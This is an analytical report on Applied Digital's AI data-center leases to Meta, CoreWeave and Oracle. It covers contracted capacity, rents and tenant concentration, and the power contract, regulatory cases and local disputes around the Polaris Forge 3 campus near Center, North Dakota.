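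Or Meta may have negotiated both campuses together. The leases in the table above look much like a single 600-megawatt order split between two sites. Applied Digital has tied later capacity to a first lease before. Its public-relations agency, JSA, reported that the Harwood tenant received a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to take the space, on another 800 megawatts there. The company also has master service agreements with hyperscalers, which should leave less to negotiate for each new lease.

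The identical rents may reflect Applied Digital's usual price rather than a joint deal, since Oracle pays the same average rent at Harwood.

Oddly, the price did not follow the rise in rents that Cummins described in July. In May, and again in June, Meta agreed to pay roughly what Oracle had agreed to the previous autumn. Meta may have fixed its price early for several campuses, or won a discount for its size or credit. Either would fit a package deal better than a series of separate purchases by a desperate customer, who would presumably have paid more. This is only a hint, because the totals are rounded and the leases may differ in ways that affect the rent.

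Including the June lease, Meta leased 810 megawatts within ten weeks, before any of its halls had opened. In July, Applied Digital described Meta as a customer that "has now chosen us three times in a row". The dates fit a single expansion plan carried out in stages at least as well as they fit three separate decisions.

CoreWeave did much the same in 2025, leasing 250 megawatts at Ellendale in May and 150 more in August, before the first building opened in October. It has not leased more since then, but that may not mean it is unhappy with the building. Applied Digital has capped the space it leases to cloud companies with weak credit, Stan reported, and CoreWeave described the partnership as strong. Still, both of Applied Digital's known repeat customers leased more space before they had used what they had already leased.

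The negotiating history would best distinguish the three explanations. If a letter of intent or an option covered both campuses before 23 April, the second lease was part of the first deal. Meta's other leases that spring would help show whether sites were scarce. Its choice of Applied Digital would mean little if it was signing with every developer that had a grid connection, including some that had never finished an AI building. The choice would mean much more if Meta had turned down similar sites at similar prices and dates.

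The best evidence of trust would be another lease signed after Meta has used the halls for some months, which is very unlikely before late 2027. Oracle may provide an earlier test, since its halls at Harwood are due between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027, and it could then decide whether to take more of the campus.

### Dependence on one tenant

In April Cummins called the new tenant "an important step in the continued diversification" of the company's customers. That was true of the first lease. The next two had the opposite effect:

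| | Total contracted revenue | CoreWeave's share | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Delta Forge 1 | $16.0 billion | 69% | none |
| After Delta Forge 1 (April) | $23.5 billion | 47% | 32% |
| After Polaris Forge 3 (May) | $31.0 billion | 35% | 48% |
| After Delta Forge 2 (June) | $36.2 billion | 30% | 56% |

After the Polaris Forge 3 lease, Meta accounted for about $15 billion of the $31 billion total and 600 of the 1,200 megawatts. The lease reduced Applied Digital's dependence on CoreWeave but not its dependence on its largest customer. By the summer, Meta's share was larger than CoreWeave's had been after the April lease. The November lease brought the total to about $41.6 billion. Meta accounts for 62% of that if it was the November tenant and 49% if it was not.

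Applied Digital got a much stronger customer in exchange, and its dispute with Character.AI shows why that matters. Character.AI, a chatbot company, was an early customer of its cloud business under a 2023 agreement that Applied Digital valued at up to $180 million. *The Applied Digital Files* (Zitron, 2026) reports that Applied Digital sued Character.AI in July 2026 for unpaid money. The complaint alleges that the customer "no longer needed and largely stopped using" the computers. The two phases of the contract described in the suit add up to only $62.6 million. This short cloud contract with a start-up was very different from a 15-year lease to Meta, but it suggests that a customer's promise to pay may be worth less once the customer no longer wants the capacity.

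A tenant's bankruptcy would be worse. Applied Digital warns that a court could let the tenant abandon its lease, and that the law may cap the landlord's claim for future rent well below the amount owed. Meta is very unlikely to go bankrupt, so replacing CoreWeave with Meta as the largest tenant makes Applied Digital more likely to collect the rent on finished halls, provided Meta stands behind the subsidiaries that sign the leases.

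A strong tenant can also make it easier to get power, since utilities demand more security from weaker ones. Cummins told Bloomberg that Applied Digital prefers a mix of 70% investment-grade tenants and 30% others. The June lease brought its contracted revenue almost exactly to that mix. But Applied Digital could meet the target by leasing the whole 70% to Meta, because the target covers the tenants' credit quality and not their number.

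Meta's good credit does not guarantee that it will keep signing leases. If Meta decided in 2028 that it had enough computing capacity, it would still owe rent on the halls it had received, about $1.35 billion a year once all three campuses were open. But Applied Digital would lose its most reliable source of new leases and have to find other customers for the sites it is now preparing. Applied Digital expects a few customers to dominate its revenue for the foreseeable future because there are few hyperscalers.

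The dependence is most dangerous before the halls open. Applied Digital reuses its designs and suppliers, and the schedules of Meta's three campuses overlap, so a faulty cooling component or a late shipment of transformers could delay more than one campus. Meta could then have claims at several sites, and Applied Digital would be negotiating with the customer that accounted for more than half of its contracted revenue as of the summer count.

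## What 1.2 GW of contracted capacity consists of

The 1,200 megawatts that Applied Digital announced in May are leased to three tenants across four campuses. The total includes only critical IT load under AI leases, so it excludes the company's 286 megawatts of crypto hosting.

### The leases behind the total

Each of these leases has a base term of about 15 years:

| Campus | Tenant | Signed | Critical IT load | Rent over the base term | Average rent per MW a year |
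|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1 | CoreWeave | May and August 2025 | 400 MW | $11.0 billion | $1.83 million |
| Polaris Forge 2 | Oracle | October 2025 | 200 MW | $5.0 billion | $1.67 million |
| Delta Forge 1 | Meta | April 2026 | 300 MW | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
| Polaris Forge 3 | Meta | May 2026 | 300 MW | $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
| **Total** | | | **1,200 MW** | **$31.0 billion** | **$1.72 million** |

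The rents add up to the $31 billion in Applied Digital's release. Oracle and Meta account for $20 billion, or 64.5%, which matches the 65% the company attributed to investment-grade hyperscalers. Their share of capacity is slightly higher, at two-thirds, because CoreWeave pays more per megawatt.

The 65% leaves out CoreWeave, despite the A3 rating that the debt on two of its Ellendale buildings had received in March.

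CoreWeave's $11 billion covers three leases. The first two, for 250 megawatts, account for about $7 billion, as NewsDakota reported when CoreWeave took the third building. That leaves about $4 billion for the last 150 megawatts. On these figures, the average annual rent would have fallen from $1.87 million per megawatt to $1.78 million within three months. The difference may be only rounding, because the two rents would be equal if the total were $11.2 billion.

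Applied Digital also gave a much larger total of $73 billion, which assumes that every tenant uses every renewal option. About 58% of it depends on decisions the tenants will not make until the 2040s and 2050s.

### Net and gross capacity

Whether the Polaris Forge 3 lease took Applied Digital past 1 gigawatt depends on which capacity is counted. By gross capacity, the company passed that mark with Delta Forge 1 on 23 April, four weeks before it announced the milestone. In May it put its total utility power at about 1,670 megawatts, including 430 for Polaris Forge 3. It therefore had about 1,240 megawatts before that lease and about 810 before Delta Forge 1.

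Applied Digital used critical IT load in its headline, which is the stricter measure and the more useful one because tenants pay rent on it. By contrast, the headline of its April release called Delta Forge 1 a "430 MW AI Factory Campus", although the lease covered 300 megawatts.

The campuses compare as follows:

| Campus | Critical IT load | Utility power | Utility power per MW of IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
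| Polaris Forge 1 | 400 MW | about 530 MW | 1.33 MW |
| Polaris Forge 2 | 200 MW | 280 MW | 1.40 MW |
| Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | 430 MW | 1.43 MW |
| Polaris Forge 3 | 300 MW | about 430 MW | 1.43 MW |

The 530 megawatts for Polaris Forge 1 was calculated by subtracting the other three campuses from the company's total, so it includes their rounding errors. Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 have the same ratio, even though Louisiana is far hotter than North Dakota and should need more power for cooling. The 430 megawatts therefore looks like a standard allowance for a 300-megawatt campus rather than an estimate of what each site will use.

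An efficiency target for Polaris Forge 2 gives a better idea of actual use. Converge Digest reported a projected *power usage effectiveness* (PUE) of 1.18 there. PUE is the electricity a whole data center uses divided by the electricity its computers use:

- 200 MW of computers × 1.18 = 236 MW for the whole site
- 236 MW − 200 MW = 36 MW for cooling, losses and other overheads
- 280 MW − 236 MW = 44 MW left over

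More than half of the gap between net and gross at Harwood is therefore spare on an average day. If all four campuses achieved the same PUE, they would draw about 1,416 megawatts with every computer at full load, about 250 megawatts less than their combined utility power.

### The leases since May

On 8 June, Applied Digital (2026) announced a 210-megawatt lease with Meta at Delta Forge 2, which raised its contracted total to 1,410 megawatts. Oracle and Meta together now lease 1,010 megawatts, so the company would pass 1 gigawatt even without CoreWeave.

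The renewal terms at Delta Forge 2 resemble those at Polaris Forge 3. The Delta Forge 2 lease would bring in $5.2 billion over its 15-year base term and $12.7 billion over 30 years if every option is used, so the average rent would be about 44% higher in the option years than in the base term. The increase at Polaris Forge 3 is 43%, and rounding could explain the difference. Meta and Applied Digital seem to have used the same pricing formula for both campuses, despite their different sizes and locations.

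The 23 November lease, for 150 megawatts and $5.4 billion, has an average rent 20% higher than Polaris Forge 3's. A small part of that difference may come from its longer term, 18 years instead of 15. If rent rises by 2% a year, for example, the average over 18 years is about 3% higher than over 15 years from the same starting rent. Most of the difference must have another cause, most likely the rise in market rents that Cummins described in July.

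The headline on Scott's article called the November deal Applied Digital's biggest lease ever. The deal is worth less than the $7.5 billion deals at Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3, and it covers half as many megawatts as either. The headline could be right only if each contract is counted separately. Applied Digital lists two leases at each of those campuses, averaging $3.75 billion each, and the November deal may be a single contract. It has the longest base term and the highest average rent of the company's AI leases.

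The location of the November capacity is less certain than its price. Scott placed it at Polaris Forge 1 in Ellendale, which he described as a 400-megawatt campus, but CoreWeave has already leased 400 megawatts there. The new tenant could not have taken over CoreWeave's third building, because losing about $4 billion in rent from CoreWeave would have left Applied Digital's total contracted rent at about $37.6 billion, and the total rose above $41 billion. If the new halls are there, they need a fourth building or an extension. Stenlund's summary of the company's announcement named no campus.

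Here is how the totals have grown:

| After the lease of | Critical IT load | Utility power | Contracted revenue | Investment-grade share, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 900 MW | about 1,240 MW | $23.5 billion | more than 50% |
| May 2026 | 1,200 MW | about 1,670 MW | $31.0 billion | about 65% |
| June 2026 | 1,410 MW | about 2,150 MW | $36.2 billion | about 70% |
| November 2026 | 1,560 MW | 2,200 MW | $41.6 billion | about 75% |

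The 1,560 megawatts is the sum of the announced leases. Stenlund gave the company's new total as more than 1.6 gigawatts, at least 40 megawatts higher. Rounding up explains the difference better than an unannounced lease would. A lease of that size at the usual rent would add about $1 billion, and the company would then presumably have claimed more than $42 billion in contracted revenue, not more than $41 billion. Applied Digital also seems to have rounded up the investment-grade share, which is 73.6% when calculated from the individual leases.

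The utility-power figures are harder to explain. They rose by 480 megawatts in June, although a 210-megawatt campus would need about 300 at the usual ratio. In November they rose by only about 50 megawatts for a lease of 150 megawatts of critical IT load. That load needs at least 150 megawatts of power, and rounding does not account for the difference.

The most likely explanation is that in June Applied Digital counted power that no tenant had yet leased, and the November tenant then took much of it. Across the two leases, utility power rose by about 1.5 megawatts for each megawatt of IT load, which is close to normal. If that is right, the gross total measures the grid connections the company has or expects at its campuses rather than the power behind its signed leases, which is another reason to prefer the net figure.

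Even the net figure includes 150 megawatts from the November lease whose delivery is still uncertain. According to Stenlund, deliveries should begin in the first half of 2028, provided that Applied Digital meets its development milestones, secures the electricity supply and obtains permits. The company counts this capacity as contracted, just as it does a finished hall at Ellendale.

### Signed, delivered and paying rent

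When Applied Digital announced 1,200 megawatts of contracted capacity in May 2026, it had delivered one 100-megawatt building, about 8% of the total. It handed over half the building in October 2025 and the rest in November, after which Applied Digital (2025) described it as operating at its full 100 megawatts of critical IT load. The building could supply that much power from then on, but CoreWeave may have used less while it was still installing its computers.

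In May, another 800 megawatts were under development across the second and third buildings at Ellendale, the two at Harwood, and Delta Forge 1. Polaris Forge 3 made up the remaining 300 megawatts.

By 1 October the company had finished the second Ellendale building, which brought the delivered total to 250 megawatts. Prior (2026), in *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio*, gave the same figure on 24 November, all of it at Ellendale. Signed capacity grew faster:

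| | 20 May 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1,200 MW | 1,560 MW |
| Delivered | 100 MW | 250 MW |
| Signed but not delivered | 1,100 MW | 1,310 MW |
| Delivered share | 8% | 16% |

Between May and November, Applied Digital delivered 150 megawatts and signed leases for another 360, so the capacity it still had to build grew by 210 megawatts. This is normal for a developer with plenty of customers, and the delivered share of its contracted capacity doubled, but the company also has more delivery dates left to meet.

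The next evidence should come from Harwood, where the company's target was to open the first halls in 2026. Prior counted no capacity in operation there in late November, with about five weeks left in the year.

Rent lags slightly behind delivery. Base rent in the August quarter was $65.8 million, about what 140 megawatts would earn at the average rent in CoreWeave's first two leases. The second Ellendale building came into use in stages, so part of it contributed little or nothing to that quarter's rent.

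The company's October filing shows when it expects the rest. Prior reported the minimum payments due under the leases signed by then, which covered 1,410 megawatts. Dividing them by the average rent across those leases, about $1.71 million per megawatt a year, gives a rough idea of how much capacity must be paying:

| Period | Minimum payments | Capacity paying rent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to May 2027 | $468 million | about 365 MW |
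| Year to May 2028 | $1.58 billion | about 925 MW |
| Year to May 2029 | $2.36 billion | about 1,380 MW |

The 250 megawatts at Ellendale would bring in about $350 million in the first of these periods. Roughly a quarter of the $468 million must therefore come from halls that were not open at the start of October. The share may be larger, because rents that rise every year start below their average.

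The last row implies that tenants will be paying rent on nearly all 1,410 megawatts from about June 2028, although the company's delivery window for Polaris Forge 3 runs to the end of that year. The schedule therefore seems to depend on most of the campus opening toward the start of that window, which leaves almost no room for delay.

Applied Digital will also have to build faster than it has. It delivered 250 megawatts in the year to 1 October 2026, or about 21 a month. To deliver the other 1,160 megawatts it had leased by June, it must average about 43 a month through the end of 2028. Building at several campuses at once makes that possible, and the company has hired and organized to do so. But it has not yet opened AI halls at two campuses in the same year.

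If Applied Digital keeps to its schedule, it will have more than 1 gigawatt in operation by mid-2028, about two years after contracting that much.

### What the capacity could run

Megawatts convert only loosely into chips. Each AI chip needs electricity for itself and for its share of the processors, memory and network equipment around it, and the total differs from one generation to the next. Two assumed values show the range:

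| Critical IT load | Chips at 2 kW each | Chips at 3 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 250 MW (delivered by October 2026) | 125,000 | 83,000 |
| 300 MW (Polaris Forge 3) | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,200 MW (contracted in May 2026) | 600,000 | 400,000 |

If a campus switches to chips that use more power, it will hold fewer of them, though it may do far more computing. The number of chips at Polaris Forge 3 could change several times during a 15-year lease while the rent continues to depend on the same 300 megawatts.

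On the same assumptions, Meta's average rent at Polaris Forge 3 is $3,300 to $5,000 per chip per year. The higher rent in the November lease would add roughly $700 to $1,000. Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a tenant loses more by leaving them unused than by paying 20% more rent. This helps explain how rents could rise so quickly, and why a tenant might care more about the opening date than the price.

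At full load, the four campuses in the May total would use more electricity than a typical large nuclear reactor generates. The largest block that any tenant has at one site is CoreWeave's 400 megawatts at Ellendale, and Meta's 810 megawatts are spread over three states. This makes the capacity less suited to training a single large model than one 1.2-gigawatt data center would be, because the chips must exchange data constantly and long distances between them slow the work. The separation matters little for answering users' questions, which each site can do independently.

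## Whether the campus can have power by August 2027

Applied Digital signed the power contract for Polaris Forge 3 with Montana-Dakota Utilities, which also serves the Ellendale campus, on 17 June 2026, four weeks after it announced the lease. The contract doesn't guarantee power by August 2027, when the first halls are due to open. Montana-Dakota doesn't have to supply electricity until a list of conditions is met, and most were still unmet in the latest public records.

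### The site near Center

On 22 June Montana-Dakota Utilities (2026) announced that the campus would be near Center, North Dakota, a small town in Oliver County, northwest of Bismarck. The 640-acre site lies west of the town.

The site's main attraction is probably the 345-kilovolt transmission line along the north side of the property. The line has been in service since 1980 and runs from Coyote Station, a coal-fired power plant, to Center. An older 115-kilovolt line runs past the southwest corner. Dave Nehring, Applied Digital's director of local and regional affairs, said in September that power was the first consideration in choosing a site, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers* (2026).

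### What the power contract provides

Montana-Dakota filed the contract, an *electric service agreement* (ESA), with North Dakota's Public Service Commission on 26 June. It blacked out the prices in the public copy, Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026). The ESA allows Applied Digital to draw up to 430 megawatts for 15 years, starting when service begins or on 28 August 2027, whichever is later.

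If power arrives on time, the ESA will expire in August 2042, and the lease could outlast it. If the lease term starts separately for each hall, a hall delivered in December 2028 would be leased until December 2043, and the tenant could then renew for up to 15 years. Applied Digital can extend the ESA only five years at a time, and only if both the utility and the commission agree. Montana-Dakota would have little reason to turn away such a large customer, but it could ask for different terms.

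Applied Digital must pay for the energy, whether it comes from the market or through another supply arrangement, and for its share of the region's generating capacity. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the regional grid and power market, requires enough dependable capacity to cover each customer's demand at the system's peak, plus a reserve. Applied Digital can meet this requirement by buying credits that represent capacity at power plants or by registering its own generators. The 430 megawatts is therefore a right to draw power, and the cost of the supply could change a good deal over 15 years.

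Some bills come every two weeks and are due within five business days. Two weeks of electricity for the full campus would cost about $6 million at a hypothetical price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, assuming the campus matches Harwood's efficiency target. Applied Digital might have to pay that before its tenant reimburses it. The utility may end the contract and cut off service permanently if Applied Digital fails to pay a capacity charge within 15 days of a written warning.

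### The conditions for service

The ESA lists eight conditions, two of which Montana-Dakota blacked out:

| Condition | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| The commission approves the ESA | Filed 26 June 2026, no ruling known |
| The commission allows a 15-year term under the utility's data-center tariff | Filed 26 June 2026, no ruling known |
| The commission grants a certificate to serve the site | Full application filed 17 July 2026, no ruling known |
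| MISO approves the connection study | Approved by 7 July 2026 |
| Enough new equipment is in service | Not known |
| Federal regulators give any approvals the utility considers necessary | Not known |
| Two undisclosed conditions | Not known |

The two companies must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet the conditions on time. The ESA remains binding in the meantime, but Montana-Dakota supplies no power until all the conditions are met or it waives those that are not. If any condition is still unmet on 31 July 2028, either company may end the contract on 30 days' notice.

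A refusal by the commission would not end the contract immediately. The companies would have ten business days to meet and discuss an appeal. Montana-Dakota doesn't have to appeal, but if the companies agreed in writing to do so, it could not terminate the contract over the refusal until the refusal became final.

These terms leave Applied Digital with much of the risk of late power. If service began in March 2028, the ESA would still be in force, and its public text contains no penalty for the utility. Applied Digital might owe its tenant rent credits, or lose the lease if the delay ran past the final date set in the lease. Its separate agreements with Montana-Dakota on building the new equipment are not public and may give it some protection.

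### Running on generators in an emergency

Montana-Dakota's tariff for data centers normally allows it to interrupt their service. At Center, the utility agreed not to do so just to save money or relieve congestion on its lines. It may still require cuts when MISO declares an emergency or calls on the generators that Applied Digital has registered, and it may disconnect customers to deal with a local emergency. The ESA does not limit how often or how long MISO emergencies may interrupt service.

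Applied Digital can comply without shutting down computers. The ESA requires only that the campus's draw from the grid fall to an agreed level. If the campus were drawing 350 megawatts and the agreed level were 50, Applied Digital could start 300 megawatts of its own generators and keep the computers running. If the generators produced only 200 megawatts, it would have to switch off 100 megawatts of load or pay any resulting penalties.

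This arrangement suits a data center better than ordinary interruptible service, but it depends on the generators, and Applied Digital is responsible for their fuel, testing and permits. Under the ESA, the campus's supply is treated as firm to the extent that Applied Digital buys capacity credits instead of relying on its own generators. The campus would then have to reduce its draw only if MISO ordered cuts to firm customers.

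Permits for generators take time. Applied Digital applied on 16 February for a state air permit for a generation plant at Ellendale, and the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality issued its *Draft Permit to Construct* (2026) on 19 May, with public comment still to come. It is unclear whether the company has a similar permit for Center. Governor Kelly Armstrong has signed a law to make it simpler to site backup generators at data centers, according to his office's *Armstrong inspects Applied Digital expansion, housing project in Ellendale, signs backup power legislation*.

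### What the utility must build

Darcy Neigum, Montana-Dakota's vice president of energy supply, described the grid work in testimony on 17 July, filed with Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Application for Permanent Authority* (2026). MISO had approved the utility's study of the connection and shared the results with interested companies ten days earlier. The study identified five pieces of work:

| Work | Timing |
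|---|---|
| A new 345 kV switching substation on or near the site | Before first service |
| Changes to the automatic protection scheme on the Coyote–Center line | Before first service |
| About 15 miles of new 345 kV line to the Nelson Lake Substation | 2029 |
| Additions at the Nelson Lake Substation | 2029 |
| Upgrades to the existing Coyote–Center line | 2029 |

The protection scheme is a set of controls that responds automatically to grid failures, for example by disconnecting equipment before other lines overload. A new 430-megawatt customer changes how power flows along the line, so the controls need new settings or equipment.

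Because an existing line reaches the property, the campus can receive its first power without waiting for the 15 miles of new line. This is the best evidence that August 2027 is achievable. But Montana-Dakota had only about 13 months after MISO's approval to complete a high-voltage substation by then. Substation equipment can take a long time to arrive, so meeting the date depends heavily on how early it was ordered. Applied Digital also needs its own transformers, because it will receive power at 345 kilovolts, far above the voltage computers can use.

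Neigum did not say how much power the campus could draw before 2029. The ESA makes the 430 megawatts subject to the availability of the utility's facilities, so the early limit could be lower. A lower limit would matter little for the first halls. If Polaris Forge 3 matched the efficiency target for Harwood, one 150-megawatt building would draw about 177 megawatts at full load and the whole campus about 354. A limit of 200 megawatts, for example, would be enough for the first building but not for both. Applied Digital plans to hand over the second building by the end of 2028, and the tenant might then be unable to use it fully for months.

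### Who pays for the grid work

Montana-Dakota estimates that the five projects will cost $110 million. It plans to charge Applied Digital the full amount, which would be less than three months of the campus's average rent.

Minnkota Power's connection for the Harwood campus, a separate project on the other side of the state, has a similar price. The commission approved it unanimously on 29 April, according to States Newsroom's *Power project AI data center gets North Dakota agency approval*. Its cost had risen to about $110 million from the $75 million Applied Digital originally agreed to pay, so the estimate at Center could rise too.

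At Center, Montana-Dakota asked the commission to waive the usual rule that a data center must pay for new facilities before construction. The utility would instead pay for the facilities and recover the money, with a return, through a separate agreement. Applied Digital could then keep more of its cash for construction. But the utility could still be owed much of the money if the campus failed, so its security against default matters more. The ESA requires Applied Digital to provide credit support, but the public copy doesn't show how much.

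Builders need electricity before the main connection is ready. On 22 June, Montana-Dakota Utilities asked to supply the construction site from the 115-kilovolt line (*Application for Temporary Authority Permit*, 2026). Its fuller request, filed on 17 July (*Application for Permanent Authority*, 2026), covers up to 8 megawatts from July 2026. Applied Digital would pay the full cost of about $1.28 million in advance.

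Eight megawatts would run cranes, heaters and some equipment tests, but one hall in the CoreWeave contract has 25 megawatts of critical IT load. Applied Digital would need either the main connection or a large set of generators to test one of these halls at full load. The substation should therefore be working some time before the tenant is due to move in.

### Roughrider's protest

Roughrider Electric Cooperative, a customer-owned utility, also serves the area around Center. When two suppliers operate in the same area, the commission weighs ten factors in deciding which should serve a new customer. These include the customer's preference, the lines already nearby, the cost, and whether a second supplier would waste money by duplicating existing facilities.

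On 30 June the commission's staff emailed Roughrider, the cooperative, to ask whether it would protest (Schmaltz, 2026, *Request for Temporary Authority Permit PSC Case No. PU-26-236*). By 17 July Roughrider had told the utility or the commission that it would. Beach (2026), in *North Dakota utility regulators take up MDU rate increase, data center cases*, reports that a group of four cooperatives, including Roughrider, also sent a letter promising a protest.

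Roughrider's detailed arguments are not in the available record, but Neigum replied in advance to the likely ones. He testified that Applied Digital had asked for Montana-Dakota's service and that Roughrider's nearby lines were too small. The closest other line that could help was a 115-kilovolt line about three miles away, owned by Basin Electric, a larger cooperative, and it could carry only part of the load. Neigum also knew of no Roughrider study of how to connect the campus.

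Neigum testified that he did not know whether Applied Digital had approached Roughrider and could not compare the two suppliers' reliability. He believed that Roughrider could not offer similar rates and terms, but was not certain.

Montana-Dakota appears to have the stronger case because the commission can easily check who owns the large line. Roughrider might answer that owning a line doesn't settle who should sell the power, since other suppliers can generally pay to use transmission lines. But Roughrider would still need its own study, and Neigum testified that Montana-Dakota's request would stay ahead of any later request in MISO's queue. If the commission refused Montana-Dakota's application, Roughrider probably couldn't connect the campus by August 2027.

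The cooperatives have also threatened to protest the smaller application for construction power, which could cause an earlier delay. Larry Oswald, Montana-Dakota's director of business development and energy services, testified that it was unclear how Roughrider could supply the builders quickly enough to avoid delaying construction.

### The missing rulings

The commission is considering the ESA in case PU-26-235 and the service certificate in case PU-26-236. It is unclear whether the commission has ruled on either. The latest available filings are from 26 June 2026 in the ESA case and 17 July in the certificate case. In the last available news report on the certificate case, on 29 July, Beach said written objections were due by 7 September and could lead to a hearing.

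The commission's earlier decisions for Applied Digital give a rough idea of how long a ruling might take:

| Earlier case | Filed | Order | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to an Ellendale ESA | 15 July 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 99 days |
| Change to another Applied Digital ESA | 5 September 2024 | 5 February 2025 | 153 days |

The dates come from the North Dakota Public Service Commission's *Order* (2024) and *Order* (2025). At the pace of those earlier cases, the commission would have ruled on the Center ESA between 3 October and 26 November 2026. It may have done so without attracting much notice. But the earlier cases concerned changes to existing contracts, while this one involves a new site and a rival supplier.

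Applied Digital and Montana-Dakota have a record with the commission, having signed two earlier ESAs for Ellendale under the same tariff. The North Dakota Public Service Commission's *Affidavit of Service by Certified and Regular Mail* (2025) records that the commission also granted a certificate for Applied Digital's expansion in Dickey County, where Ellendale lies. Approval at Center therefore looks more likely than refusal. The greater risk to the August 2027 date is a long hearing, or an approval with changes that one of the companies will not accept.

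Montana-Dakota could start some work before it has every approval, as Minnkota did at Harwood under a waiver. But it would risk spending money on a substation for a customer it might not be allowed to serve.

### The effect on other customers' bills

Montana-Dakota told the commission that its other customers would not pay for the facilities at Center under any circumstances. It also expects the ESA to benefit all its North Dakota customers, partly because a large new user can help pay for the existing grid.

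Beach reported that, according to the utility, large users had brought its North Dakota customers $45.4 million in benefits over three years, or about $62 each. These figures don't match, because $62 each would mean about 730,000 customers. That is close to the population of the whole state, where many people buy power from other suppliers. The $62 may be the benefit to a typical household, with larger customers receiving more.

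These benefits have not prevented higher bills. On 30 June, four days after it filed the Applied Digital contract, Montana-Dakota asked for a 14.5% rate increase. On 26 August the commission approved a temporary increase of about $12.90 a month for a typical household while it considers the full request (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota regulators approve short-term electric rate increase for MDU*). Travis Jacobson, the utility's vice president for regulatory affairs, told state lawmakers that data centers had nothing to do with the request, and attributed it to higher operating costs, including labor, and investment in the grid. The new campus is very unlikely to be responsible, because it was not yet using any power.

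Applied Digital's data center could still raise its neighbors' costs, even though the company is paying for facilities. If a data center uses more electricity than nearby lines can bring in cheaply, the grid operator must turn to more expensive plants. This happened around Williston, in the northwest of the state, where the Atlas Power data center strained the grid and contributed to higher costs, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Data center dilemma*. Montana-Dakota did not serve that data center, but the congestion affected the utility, and its customers temporarily paid an extra charge for a legal dispute over the problem.

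The opposite has happened in Ellendale so far. The campus there uses the region's surplus wind power, and Montana-Dakota's customers have received money back as a result. The Center campus could have either effect. It is close to power plants, and MISO's study identified upgrades to handle the new load, but most of those upgrades will not be ready until 2029. Mike Swartz, who lives within two miles of the Harwood campus, warned that North Dakota's surplus would be gone in three years if developers built every planned data center. In that case, people across the region could pay more for energy even if Applied Digital covered the full cost of its own connection.

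### The dispute in Oliver County

The Public Service Commission decides who may supply the campus with power, but it has almost no say over whether the campus is built. In North Dakota, a data-center developer needs only local permits to build. State representative Anna Novak tried to require a state certificate as well, but Applied Digital and several electric cooperatives opposed the bill, and lawmakers turned it into a study.

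On 12 December 2024 Oliver County adopted a moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mines until it had changed its land-use rules, according to *North Dakota Moratoria*, an online tracker that lists the moratorium as active. It is unclear whether the moratorium still applied on 26 February 2026, when Mike Henke, a local farmer, argued before the county's planning and zoning board for a moratorium on data-center construction.

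*Oliver County*, an undated online petition, also called for a moratorium. It said a contract was pending for a large Applied Digital development between Center and Hannover. Opponents wrote that they respected the rights of the landowners who had signed, but they objected to the campus's energy use, traffic, noise, pollution and effect on the landscape. Neighboring Mercer County passed a one-year moratorium in March 2026. Mike Berg, who farms in both counties, told Minot Daily News that such pauses gave officials time for "proper planning and guardrails for industry and safeguards for residents".

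Supporters point to Ellendale, a town of about 1,100 whose mayor, Don Flaherty, expects Applied Digital to bring 300 to 350 permanent jobs and 400 to 600 new residents. He also expects the city's taxable value to grow more than tenfold from $3.5 million at the end of 2025. Nehring said the company would probably be North Dakota's largest property taxpayer by 2028 or 2029, paying more than $25 million a year.

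The town of Center would probably receive less tax revenue from Applied Digital than Ellendale does. Ellendale annexed the company's land in early 2025, which allowed the city to tax it. Neigum testified that the site near Center was unlikely to become part of any town in the foreseeable future. Oliver County and its schools could still collect property tax.

A moratorium would delay the campus most if Applied Digital still lacked a permit. Counties often exempt projects they have already approved, although that depends on how they write the rule. Public reports do not make clear which county permits the campus has or whether it still needs any.

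### Construction so far

The little evidence available suggests that work had begun by late summer. Applied Digital wanted construction power from July, and on 9 September Nehring told an energy conference in Bismarck that "what we're building west of Center" would be good for Oliver County. His remark is weak evidence of progress, because a company may say this when it has done little more than level the ground. No detailed account of the work has appeared, so the number of walls or transformers in place is unknown.

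If construction started in July 2026, the building would be finished between July 2027 and January 2028, based on the 12 to 18 months Applied Digital usually takes for a building of this size. August 2027 is near the early end of that range, and the work must continue through a North Dakota winter. The company could still meet its target for first operations by finishing one hall before the rest. The building's schedule therefore seems about as tight as the power supply's, and a delay to either would hold up the opening.

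On 12 November, Minot Daily News' *Energy company to fuel data center* (2026) still described an Applied Digital data center in Oliver County as "proposed", though that may be a later project. The article was about the Missouri Bend Energy Center, a 1,200-megawatt gas-fired plant that Base Electron wants to build for the data center. The plant would produce nearly three times as much power as the ESA allows Polaris Forge 3 to draw, so Applied Digital may be planning a much larger presence in the county.

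Base Electron has the same co-founders as Applied Digital but is a separate company. It plans to sell Applied Digital electricity under a long-term contract. The founders could have interests on both sides, so Applied Digital's shareholders will want to know whether the price is fair. The $2.4 billion plant still needs county and state permits. Base Electron hopes to break ground in spring 2027 and start running the plant in the second half of 2030, about three years after the first halls at Polaris Forge 3 are due to open.

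## Whether the rent will exceed the cost of building and borrowing

If Polaris Forge 3 opens as planned, Meta will owe rent averaging about $500 million a year. Applied Digital's profit depends on how far the rent exceeds the cost of running the campus and paying the investors who finance it. In November, Cummins said tenants paid a yield in the low double digits and the company borrowed at around 7%. Those figures cover the whole business, but others allow an estimate for Polaris Forge 3.

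### The yield on the campus

The yield is a year's rent after running costs, divided by the cost of building. In the quarter to May 2026, the first AI building at Ellendale earned $44.1 million in base rent, or $39.9 million after running costs, property tax and insurance, according to Applied Digital. Those costs come to about $17 million a year for 100 megawatts. At the same rate, Polaris Forge 3 would cost about $50 million a year to run and would earn about $450 million a year after those costs. This excludes head-office costs, which were roughly $110 million in the year to May, not counting stock awards.

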